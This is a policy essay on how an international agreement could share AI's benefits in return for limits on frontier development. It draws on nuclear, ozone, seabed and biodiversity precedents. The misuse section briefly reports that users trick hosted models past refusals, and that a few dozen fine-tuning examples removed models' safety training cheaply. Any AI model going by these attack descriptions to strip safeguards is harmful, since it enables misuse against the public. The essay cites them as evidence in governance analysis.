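Opponents argued that the caps would push customers towards China. Oracle, an American cloud company, called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet export many advanced chips, so buyers could not get them elsewhere. The tiers also caused offence, since India and many NATO members were in the second.

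The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, complained of burdensome regulation and damage to relations with dozens of "second-tier" countries, and promised a replacement. Nobody therefore knows how many governments would have accepted the conditions. The withdrawal shows that one supplier's conditions can disappear after an election. A treaty with several suppliers might reduce that risk.

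### Would the benefits spread anyway?

A government has little reason to accept inspections in return for something it can already buy or download. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. By 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling fast. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of using a model that performed as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell by a factor of more than 280.

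Chinese companies have further weakened the offer of model access. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones despite export controls on chips. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models. Access to an American model is therefore worth only its advantage over a Chinese model that is free to download.

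An agreement could close this gap if China stayed out. Suppose the United States and its allies stopped at today's capabilities and China did not. If Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead is right, and Chinese companies kept releasing their best models, those models would catch up in well under a year. Access to the coalition's models would then give other countries almost no incentive to join. If China joined and accepted the same limits, the gap could last, though countries could still keep any models they had already downloaded.

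However, open-weight models make offers of computing power more valuable. A large model is free to download but expensive to run. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and the chips needed for advanced AI in only 30 of those. A country without this hardware has more use for computing power now that it has models to run. This effect is limited, because developers are also releasing small versions that run on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, is an example.

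Markets also leave many people out. The $18 of monthly usage in the earlier example came to about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Falling prices should reduce that burden, but countries would still need power lines and nurses trained to use the software. The redundancy objection is therefore strong against offering ordinary model access to middle-income countries, but much weaker against offering compute, infrastructure or money to poor ones.

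### Reducing misuse

Widening access to AI also widens access for criminals, terrorists and repressive governments. Poorer countries may be least able to cope with the harm. Suppliers have three main safeguards.

With staged access, a developer first gives a new model to a small group of trusted users, looks for dangerous abilities, and widens access as it learns to control them. This gives defenders time to prepare, but the last treaty members to get the model may have to wait until a free equivalent is about to appear.

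Customer checks require users to prove who they are and sometimes what they intend to do. They can stop a known criminal from opening an account, but not someone who steals one or buys access from a reseller. They are also of little use when the customer is a government that plans to use the model for surveillance, since the members may want that same government to sign the agreement.

Hosting the model lets the supplier watch for abuse and cut off offenders, but users sometimes trick models into answering requests they should refuse. Letting customers retrain a hosted model adds the risk that they will remove its safety training. Gomes describes a 2024 study in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

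Combining the safeguards helps. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the shared cluster's 790,000 users, or 79 people, wants to do serious harm. If customer checks stop 80% of them, 16 remain, and if monitoring catches three-quarters of those, four remain. That may be tolerable if the worst they can do is commit fraud, but not if any one of them could start an epidemic. Members could therefore share models widely for most purposes but keep the few most dangerous abilities, such as detailed help with engineering viruses, out of the shared versions.

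The only reliable safeguard for open-weight models is not to release them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall a released model and that users can bypass its protections. The UK AI Security Institute found in tests that a few dozen training examples can remove these protections within minutes.

Recipients may have reasons to accept safety conditions beyond getting the shared benefits. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that investment in safety supports long-term development. A hospital, for example, is more likely to adopt a model it can rely on. The argument is persuasive for ordinary reliability and security, but it doesn't give a poor country much reason to guard against distant catastrophes.

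### Can restriction make things worse?

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering an alternative may move the danger somewhere less visible. People who can't get a supervised model will use an unsupervised one, buy smuggled chips, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Poor countries will depend more on foreign companies, and regulators will know less about who is using AI and for what.

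His evidence shows that people get around restrictions. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research company, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by an international group of experts for the World Internet Conference, also argues that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. The World Internet Conference is based in China, the main target of those controls.

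Leaks alone don't prove that restrictions reduce safety. The smuggled chips numbered about 5,000 at 2025 prices, a tenth of what a single second-tier country could have bought under the Diffusion Framework, although other smugglers have presumably escaped detection. Employees who use a banned chatbot at work are also a poor guide to what governments or terrorists would do. The ease of retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that hosting is imperfect, but a host can still screen the training examples or switch off retraining, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

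The argument is stronger against restriction alone than against restriction combined with sharing. Gomes himself expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where regulators can see it. He would prefer to spread models widely and run them on chips with built-in controls, like those Aarne and Petrie propose. That would take years, because the many chips already in use lack such controls. In the meantime, a hospital or software company with access to a cheap and reliable hosted service would have little reason to look elsewhere, though anyone who wanted to avoid supervision could still use open-weight models.

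## Paying for the benefits and dividing them among states

Before members can offer subsidised models, computing credits or cash transfers, they must agree on who pays and how much each country gets. Rich states and AI companies will argue about the cost, and recipients with one another about their shares.

### Who could pay

Governments could pay from general taxation. The UN already divides the cost of its budget among members on a scale based mainly on national income, and an AI fund could use the same scale. This would require no new tax, but the fund would have to compete with schools and armies for money in every national budget.

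Governments could instead impose a levy on AI companies, so the fund would grow with the industry. Or companies could pledge donations, which would require no legislation but would leave each company free to refuse.

A levy on AI companies' revenue would raise less than the size of the AI boom suggests. Benjamin Todd's *AI Wasn't Overhyped* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. A 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, less than the IAEA had for technical cooperation in 2024. A 1% levy would raise $1 billion, or about 25 cents for each of four billion people. If moderate use of a leading model costs $18 a month, $1 billion would pay for a year's use by 4.6 million people.

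A levy that covered Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers would raise more, though officials would have to decide how much of a search engine's revenue comes from AI. Members could also give each recipient more by spending the money only on the few states whose participation matters most. Ten states sharing $1 billion equally would get $100 million each.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not earn without breakthroughs in AI that transform the economy. A company may find it easier to make this promise before it has earned the money. The share rises in steps, like an income tax, but the steps are based on the size of the profit relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

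| Part of the company's annual profit | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy is assumed to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

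The clause would raise very little at present. World output exceeds $110 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would fall short of that even if all their revenue were profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025, so it would owe 1% of the excess, or at most about $220 million. A government deciding now whether to admit inspectors would have to put a value on much larger donations that may never come.

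O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would allow the pledge, even though directors must act in their corporation's interest and the pledge could mean giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts usually defer to managers about donations and judge a decision by what managers could foresee when they made it. A company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit would face an expected cost today of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although the whole company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year.

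This defence weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. At a 50% chance, the expected cost in the same example would be about $32 billion, and shareholders could more plausibly argue that no sensible manager would give that away. Companies therefore have the strongest legal case for signing while the profits still look unlikely.

Enforcing the pledge is another problem. Courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the clause would need to be part of a contract with somebody who could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes and creative accounting, such as a company earning its profits through an affiliate that never signed. They accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall, but a pledge needs no political majority and makes it easier to send money abroad.

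### Dividing a billion dollars

Suppose a 1% levy has raised $1 billion and four invented states qualify for a share. In the last column, each state gets $20 million plus a share of the rest based on its population.

| Population | Equal shares | Equal shares, per person | By population | $20 million each, rest by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $250 million | $50.00 | $3 million | $23 million |
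| 50 million | $250 million | $5.00 | $30 million | $48 million |
| 200 million | $250 million | $1.25 | $121 million | $131 million |
| 1,400 million | $250 million | $0.18 | $846 million | $798 million |

The largest state would object to equal shares, because each of its citizens would get 18 cents while each citizen of the smallest state would get $50. But the other three states would get more from equal shares than from shares based on population, so they would outvote the largest if each state had one vote.

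Dividing the money by population gives each state about 60 cents per person. The smallest state would complain that its $3 million buys fewer than a hundred H100 chips, and that an AI regulator costs nearly as much in a small country as in a large one. The payers might also object, because 85% of their money would go to a single state, which might already have an AI industry. A minimum payment would help the smallest state a great deal and reduce the largest state's share by less than 6%.

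None of these formulas is based on what each state would need in order to join. Suppose that the four states, from smallest to largest, would need $60 million, $40 million, $100 million and $500 million to be better off as members. The largest would stay out if shares were equal, and the two smallest would stay out if shares were based on population. Paying each state exactly what it needs would bring in all four for $700 million, but every state would have a reason to exaggerate its needs, and the states most willing to join would get the least.

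### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which works alongside the treaty's ban on trade with non-members, limits this exaggeration by paying developing countries only the "incremental costs" of complying, meaning the expenses that the treaty causes. If a factory spends $3 million on a new refrigerator line but would have spent $1 million replacing old machines anyway, the incremental cost is $2 million. Engineers can check such a claim, unlike a government's claim about how much it dislikes inspections.

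Richer members of the Montreal Protocol pay into its Multilateral Fund according to the UN scale of assessments. A committee of fourteen, half from donor countries and half from recipients, decides which projects to support. In 1990 donors agreed on $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries, mainly China and India, joined.

The three-year budgets listed by the Multilateral Fund total $6.2 billion since 1991, and rose to $965 million for 2024–2026. The total overstates what donors have given, because some budgets include money left over from earlier ones. Donors had paid in more than $4 billion by late 2019.

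Even this fund now faces resistance. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of that is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the rest is carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers roughly half the estimated need. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum did not match the real needs.

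The donors had some grounds for offering less. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Australia and the United States thought the previous round had far exceeded what recipients needed. The panel also conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 developing countries would ratify the treaty's latest amendment. Countries would have more trouble agreeing on a figure for an AI fund, because there is no standard estimate of what it costs a country to forgo frontier AI.

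### Mining and genes from the deep sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind", as the Moon Agreement did for lunar resources. Under the convention, an International Seabed Authority would license private miners, collect payments from them, share the proceeds, and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology, and member states would have to help finance its first mine.

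The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join on those terms. In 1994, when the convention was about to take effect almost entirely among developing countries, negotiators removed the compulsory technology sales, production limits and duty to finance the Enterprise. They also gave rich states more control over the Authority's decisions. Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined within about three years. The US Senate has still not approved the convention.

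The revision got rich states to join by reducing what they would have to share. The Authority has had no mining royalties to distribute because no company has begun commercial mining under its rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for seabed mining beyond national waters. These permits would let companies bypass the Authority.

In 2023, governments agreed a treaty that covers genetic material from the high seas, such as a useful enzyme from a deep-sea microbe. It took effect in January 2026. Developed members must pay a special fund half as much as they contribute to the treaty's running costs, whether or not anyone profits from the material. If they contributed $8 million a year to those costs, the fund would get $4 million. That is very little, but they owe it from the start. The members' first conference is due by January 2027, and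 members may later replace this payment with one linked to sales.

### The Cali Fund

Anyone can download genetic data from public databases, just as anyone can download an open-weight model. A drug company can use a gene sequence from a Brazilian frog without paying Brazil. In 2024 governments agreed to set up the Cali Fund to recover some of the value companies get from such data. Large companies in seven sectors, one of which includes AI services that use the data, should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but this is voluntary.

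The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Its first contribution, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*, was $1,000 that November from TierraViva AI, a British startup run by a researcher who had worked on the ideas behind the fund. Devex's *The problem with zombie funds* treats the case as an example of governments' habit of creating funds and leaving them empty.

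*From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) estimates that the fund would get $3.6 billion a year if all 21,690 eligible companies paid, and $929 million with realistic voluntary participation. The sector that includes AI would supply about a quarter of the first sum but only 11% of the second, so its payments would fall from about $900 million to about $100 million. Pharmaceutical companies' payments would fall by only about half. These figures leave out American companies, because the United States does not belong to the biodiversity convention behind the fund. Makowska-Curran expects participation to start low, so even $929 million would take years to reach.

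The choice between profit and revenue matters too. In Makowska-Curran's model, a company pays 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue, whichever is smaller. A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe nothing if it made no profit, and $50 million (0.1% of its revenue) if it made a profit of $10 billion. A fund that depended on fast-growing AI companies could therefore go without income for years while they spent more than they earned.

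How to divide the money is also unsettled. The criteria under discussion are a country's biodiversity, its needs and the origin of the genetic data. Makowska-Curran finds that using origin alone would send 48% of the money to mostly rich Western countries and 6.4% to Africa, even though it sounds fair to the countries that supplied the genes. An AI fund could have the same problem. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes profit-sharing partly as compensation for the human work that went into training data. Since much of that data is in English, a formula based on its origin would favour the United States and Britain.

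Less obvious choices, such as how to combine scores, also affect how money is divided. Suppose two countries are scored from 0 to 1 on biodiversity and on need. One scores 0.9 on biodiversity and 0.1 on need, and the other scores 0.5 on both. If officials add the scores, the countries tie and get half the money each. If they multiply the scores, the results are 0.09 and 0.25, and the second country gets nearly three-quarters of the money. Makowska-Curran calculates that such technical choices can shift up to 13 percentage points of the Cali Fund's money away from Western countries without any change in the stated weights.

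The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the October 2026 biodiversity conference, kept the two rates as a guide and proposed a working group to develop the fund further.

### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Indonesia got better terms by withholding something that companies needed. In 2007 it stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, vaccine makers that use WHO's influenza network together contribute $28 million a year, and those that receive samples promise vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

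The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend this approach to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO, at least half of that for free. But governments left the detailed terms to an annex due by May 2026, and no state could sign the agreement until the annex was adopted.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are pessimistic about the record in health, where poorer countries have rarely received the products developed from their genetic resources. They suggest looking for similar bargaining power in AI. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand better terms in return for access to that market.

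### Why some funds get paid

A legal duty to pay does not ensure that states pay, as the seabed regime shows, and some voluntary funds collect money well without one. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, relies on pledges. Governments and other public donors paid about 96% of the $68.6 billion they pledged for 2001 to 2022, according to the Global Fund's *Pledges and Contributions*. Their pledges were for definite amounts and periods, so anyone could see who had not paid.

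The Multilateral Fund and the flu framework also set known sums for identifiable payers, who get something they want in return. Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without China and India, and vaccine makers needed virus samples. By contrast, a company that pays nothing into the Cali Fund can still use the same free data.

For AI, this favours a levy that companies must pay to sell in members' markets, perhaps as a condition of the certificates that Trager and colleagues propose. A developer that refused to pay would lose customers in those markets. State contributions could fund the first few years, since they don't depend on how fast AI profits grow.

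### The proposed UN fund for AI

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). A 3% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would raise that much in a year.

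A report by the United Nations Secretary-General outlines voluntary ways to raise the money. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, they include joint financing with development banks, donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, and bonds that would let the fund spend money donors have promised before it arrives. Creditors could also forgive a country's debts if it spent the money it would have repaid on AI skills and infrastructure. Grants could depend on results, such as the number of officials trained.

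The $3 billion is a target, and no state or company owes a fixed share of it. The bonds would not fix this, because investors will lend against future donations only if they trust donors to make them. The fund would also do little to attract members to an agreement that limits AI unless it reserved some of its money for states that joined.

### Taxing companies abroad

Most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, and a multinational company has some choice over where it records its profits. Suppose an American developer sells $100 million of subscriptions in Kenya through a local subsidiary, which pays the parent company $95 million for the use of its model and records the remaining $5 million as profit in Kenya. A 1% levy on that profit would raise $50,000, while a 1% levy on sales would raise $1 million.

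Countries that tax a foreign company's sales risk a conflict with that company's home government. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3% tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. An AI levy would therefore need either American consent or enough large markets acting together to withstand retaliation.

Because treaties bind governments, while companies own the models and earn the money, each member would have to pass its own law to collect the levy. Its companies would lobby to weaken that law, particularly if competitors in non-member states paid nothing. Dennis and colleagues list shares in AI companies as another possibility. A fund that owned shares would not take cash from a company that was losing money, though existing owners would have to give up part of their stake.

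A levy on AI companies and a fund that holds their shares could both work against the agreement's purpose. If frontier limits slowed the companies' growth, the levy would raise less money and the fund's shares would be worth less. Recipient states would then have a financial reason to vote for looser limits. Fixed contributions from governments avoid this conflict of interest.

### Voters in donor countries and elites in recipient countries

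Governments are cutting the budgets that would pay those contributions. Funding for the multilateral system, which includes the UN and the development banks, fell by 15% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*. A third of the main donor countries announced large aid cuts in 2025, and most of them plan more through 2027. If AI also puts people out of work in donor countries, voters may want any AI revenue spent on them first. A finance minister could defend payments to foreign governments more easily if the money bought inspections that made people at home safer.

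Some of the money may never reach the people it is meant for. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers found that when the World Bank paid money to 22 countries that depended heavily on aid, their residents' deposits in offshore financial centres rose by about 7.5% of the amount. The researchers could not see who owned the accounts, but the timing suggests that politicians and their associates took a share. At the same rate, about $75 million of a $1 billion benefit-sharing fund would end up offshore.

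To limit theft, a fund can pay schools or clinics directly, publish every transfer, or follow the Cali Fund, where at least half the money is expected to go toward the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities. But these safeguards, like paying citizens directly, bypass the officials who decide whether their country joins. A corrupt government may be more willing to sign if it can steal the money, but a later government may see little reason to keep an agreement that enriched only the officials who signed it.

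## Making the promises believable over time

Even with reliable payers and an agreed formula, a fund works only if everyone expects it to keep paying. A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a deal, but one expects the other will later gain more by breaking it. In an AI agreement, the provider of benefits may stop delivering them once others have given up their own programmes, and a recipient may take the benefits and leave.

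Suppose a leading state promises model access to a partner that closes its frontier programme. Providing access costs the leader 3 a year, while a revived programme would harm it by 10. As the partner's researchers leave and its methods age, the potential harm from restarting falls by a third each year, to 6.7 in the second year, 4.4 in the third and just under 3 in the fourth. Access then costs the leader more than the harm it prevents, so the leader does better by ending it. If faster progress halved the harm each year, the leader would end access in the third year.

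The partner can foresee this and ask for everything in advance, but it could then keep the chips and money and restart its programme. Stafford and Trager's pact avoids the problem only because the leader keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

The problem may be worse for AI than for earlier technologies. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with better AI can use it to develop the next generation faster, so a small lead may grow until no other state can catch up. A lagging state therefore has the most bargaining power at the start. The leader would rather keep its lead and promise not to use it against others, for instance by agreeing not to develop technology that could disable other states' nuclear weapons. Checking that promise could eventually require monitoring the leader's entire research system.

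Models also go out of date within months. A supplier could technically keep its promise while delivering an old model or running it slowly. A treaty could instead require suppliers to provide whatever model their own customers get, but recipients could not easily tell whether a supplier was keeping a better one for itself. Ageing does give suppliers some protection, because a recipient that leaves the agreement with a copy of a model will soon find it obsolete. That protection weakens if the agreement succeeds in limiting new development, because old models then stay valuable for longer.

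### Two reactors for North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactors and promised eventually to dismantle them. The United States promised it two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would also get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

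The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, more than the United States was willing to pay alone, so in 1995 it founded a consortium with Japan and South Korea, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). South Korea offered to pay 70% of the cost and Japan about $1 billion. Aoki (2017) explains in *KEDO* that the oil was the more immediate problem. Republicans, who mostly disliked the deal, had won both houses of Congress weeks after it was signed. The Clinton administration told Congress to expect American costs of $20 million to $30 million a year, but American payments reached $90.5 million in 2002 and totalled $403.7 million, according to Manyin and Nikitin (2010) in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*.

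Oil often arrived late. By 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt, and North Korea had begun maintenance work at its plutonium separation plant in response, according to a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 105-652*). KEDO did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999 or pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. In June 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the reactors would probably not be ready until well after 2010.

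In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO stopped its oil deliveries starting in December. North Korea then expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. KEDO ended the project on 31 May 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, the consortium had spent $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion.

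KEDO blames North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the required steps. North Korea claims, in KCNA's *U.S. is chiefly to blame for worst situation in Korea* (2003), that KEDO had only prepared the site and that the oil was the only promise the United States kept. It also accuses the United States of maintaining sanctions and nuclear threats after promising to normalise relations. Both sides demanded compensation. Both accounts are partly true. The reactors were already years late when the enrichment dispute began. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working plant.

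The agreement protected the suppliers fairly well. KEDO would deliver the key nuclear parts only after inspectors settled their questions about North Korea's past plutonium production, so North Korea never got a reactor. But almost all the construction money went to factories in Japan and South Korea, as 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) points out, which left North Korea with little to lose except the oil. Even finished reactors might have been useless, because North Korea's electricity grid could not have handled even one, and no KEDO member wanted to spend the more than $1 billion needed to upgrade the grid.

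Keeping its old reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods gave North Korea its own protection, because it could quickly resume making plutonium if the other side broke its word. The freeze lasted eight years, which was a real gain, but the same arrangement let North Korea leave with material for bombs.

### Sanctions relief for Iran

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept more inspections. Sanctions had cost it more than $100 billion in revenue between 2012 and 2014, according to *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?*. Iran would get relief from sanctions and access to more than $100 billion in frozen assets once inspectors had certified its first steps. The deal took effect in January 2016.

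The Iran nuclear deal guarded against Iranian cheating much better than against American withdrawal. The Forward's *Nuclear Deal Will Unlock $100B in Frozen Iran Assets* reports that UN sanctions could return within 65 days if Iran broke the rules. If the United States left, Iran's main remedy was to resume the activities it had limited.

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. The White House argued that the deal had enriched the Iranian government while at best delaying its ability to pursue a bomb. It also complained that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's part in regional conflicts. Iran said it had kept its side of the bargain, and Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors' reports confirmed its compliance at first. President Hassan Rouhani promised to keep complying as long as Iran received the economic benefits. As those disappeared,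 Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognise it.

The Obama administration had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Doing so might have made withdrawal politically harder, but would not have ruled it out. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, after giving six months' notice.

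### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

A country that imports reactor fuel may fear that its supplier will cut it off for political reasons, and build its own enrichment plant as insurance. The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to make such plants unnecessary. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million for the bank if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave nearly $50 million, the EU up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million.

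The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010, and the store opened in Kazakhstan in August 2017. By the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. A country with a clean inspection record can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply fails for reasons other than a commercial dispute. The agency's head applies criteria that the board approved in advance, so no supplier can veto a sale.

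No country is known to have used the bank. This could mean that the bank discourages suppliers from cutting countries off, or simply that the ordinary market is reliable. Some developing countries also suspected that the bank's real aim was to discourage them from enriching uranium themselves. Russia or China might still be able to obstruct shipments from the reserve, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and its main export routes run through those two countries.

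An AI agreement could similarly give an international body its own reserve of computing power. But chips become outdated in a few years, whereas uranium keeps for decades. The body would have to keep buying new chips, probably from the same suppliers the reserve was meant to guard against.

### Justen's proposal

In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Michel Justen considers how the United States could trade AI's benefits for commitments from other countries. It could offer benefits as a reward for joining a coalition on safe development, as in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Trading benefits could also help the United States keep its lead, which might give it time for more safety work. For example, the United States could offer Taiwan protection in return for secure chip supplies, or give a rival defensive AI tools if the rival stopped its riskiest projects.

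Justen's list of possible benefits includes money, monitored access to models, military protection and "seats at the table", such as a role in testing American models. He doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing advanced AI, because China would fear that the United States would later break its promise and keep sole control of the technology. The United States might have to share power as well as benefits, for instance by giving China a veto over some decisions.

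Justen recommends that the United States make its promises believable by building a record of keeping smaller ones, letting an international body check deliveries, proceeding in reversible steps, and agreeing on penalties in advance. He notes that a benefit requires more trust if the United States can easily revoke it. This is awkward for the designers of an agreement, since hosted models are good incentives precisely because suppliers can cut them off.

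Justen also warns that offering rewards for slowing down may encourage states to speed up first, so that they have more to bargain with. His most serious worry, which he leaves unsolved, is that a country with sufficiently advanced AI could break any promise without consequences. This problem counts against using benefit-sharing to protect an American lead, since American promises would become less believable as the lead grew. An agreement that also limited the leader would at least slow this loss of credibility.

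### Stages and escrow

Delivering benefits in stages limits what either side can lose. If a package worth 100 arrives in ten equal parts, each in return for a verified step, a state that cheats can gain at most 10 it has not earned. This approach suits model access better than nuclear reactors, because a state can use each month of access as it arrives but cannot use a reactor until it is finished.

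Stages work poorly if the last one is much more valuable than the others, because once the parties reach it, neither has a later stage to lose. They also fail if the parties disagree about what triggers a payment. On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal, according to Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The text in Axios' *READ* (2026) promises waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately upon the signing". But Iran International's *US says Iran won't get funds upfront under MoU* (2026) reports that American officials denied that Iran would get sanctions relief or frozen assets on signing. One official, quoted by CNN, described relief as a "dial" that the United States would turn up as Iran's behaviour improved.

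Money paid into escrow, where a third party holds it until the recipient meets agreed conditions, protects the recipient if the provider changes its mind. This worked in January 1981, when the United States transferred nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an Algerian account at the Bank of England. Algeria authorised the release of the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. That was a single exchange, and it was easy to verify that the hostages were free.

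Escrow fails if the holder gives in to pressure. In September 2023, $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar to pay for food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, the United States and Qatar agreed to stop Iran from using the money.

Justen suggests that both sides could make deposits, and that a cheater's deposit could go to its rival. A $10 billion deposit might deter a state that expected to gain $5 billion by cheating, but not one that expected to gain lasting military superiority.

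### Shared data centres and licensed chips

Members could put a data centre in a neutral country and require both supplier and recipient to approve any change in who may use it. This would protect the recipient from a sudden cut-off and the supplier from secret misuse. But the two could deadlock, and the host government could seize the site. For example, North Korea kept about $44.5 million worth of KEDO's equipment and facilities when the organisation's staff left the country.

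Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing models through secure chips in the recipient's country. The recipient could run a model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the supplier could not take it back. This would make the supplier's promise very believable, but members could no longer punish a recipient by withdrawing the model.

Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. If only the supplier issued licences, they would protect only the supplier. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual version, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's computing power. They do not expect the blocs to do this often, but being able to would give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology.

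A government might also threaten to withhold licences in an unrelated dispute, which would put hospitals and banks that used the chips at risk. A hidden flaw could even let one bloc disable the other's chips while its own kept running. As a safeguard, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would work only if both processors authorised it. Inspectors could also test chips at random. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But a state with its own chip factories could leave the agreement gradually by making chips that needed no licence.

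### Several suppliers and notice periods

Having several suppliers protects recipients only if those suppliers can act independently. When the United States left the Iran deal, the other five powers stayed, but many of their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. European governments set up a payment channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. AI suppliers in different countries may likewise all depend on chips that the United States can restrict. But if suppliers are independent, a recipient that one of them cuts off for breaking the rules can turn to another, so the suppliers would have to agree to act together against violators.

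Notice periods protect the remaining members by giving them time to respond before another leaves. Finke acknowledges that the four months proposed for an AI agreement would be shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

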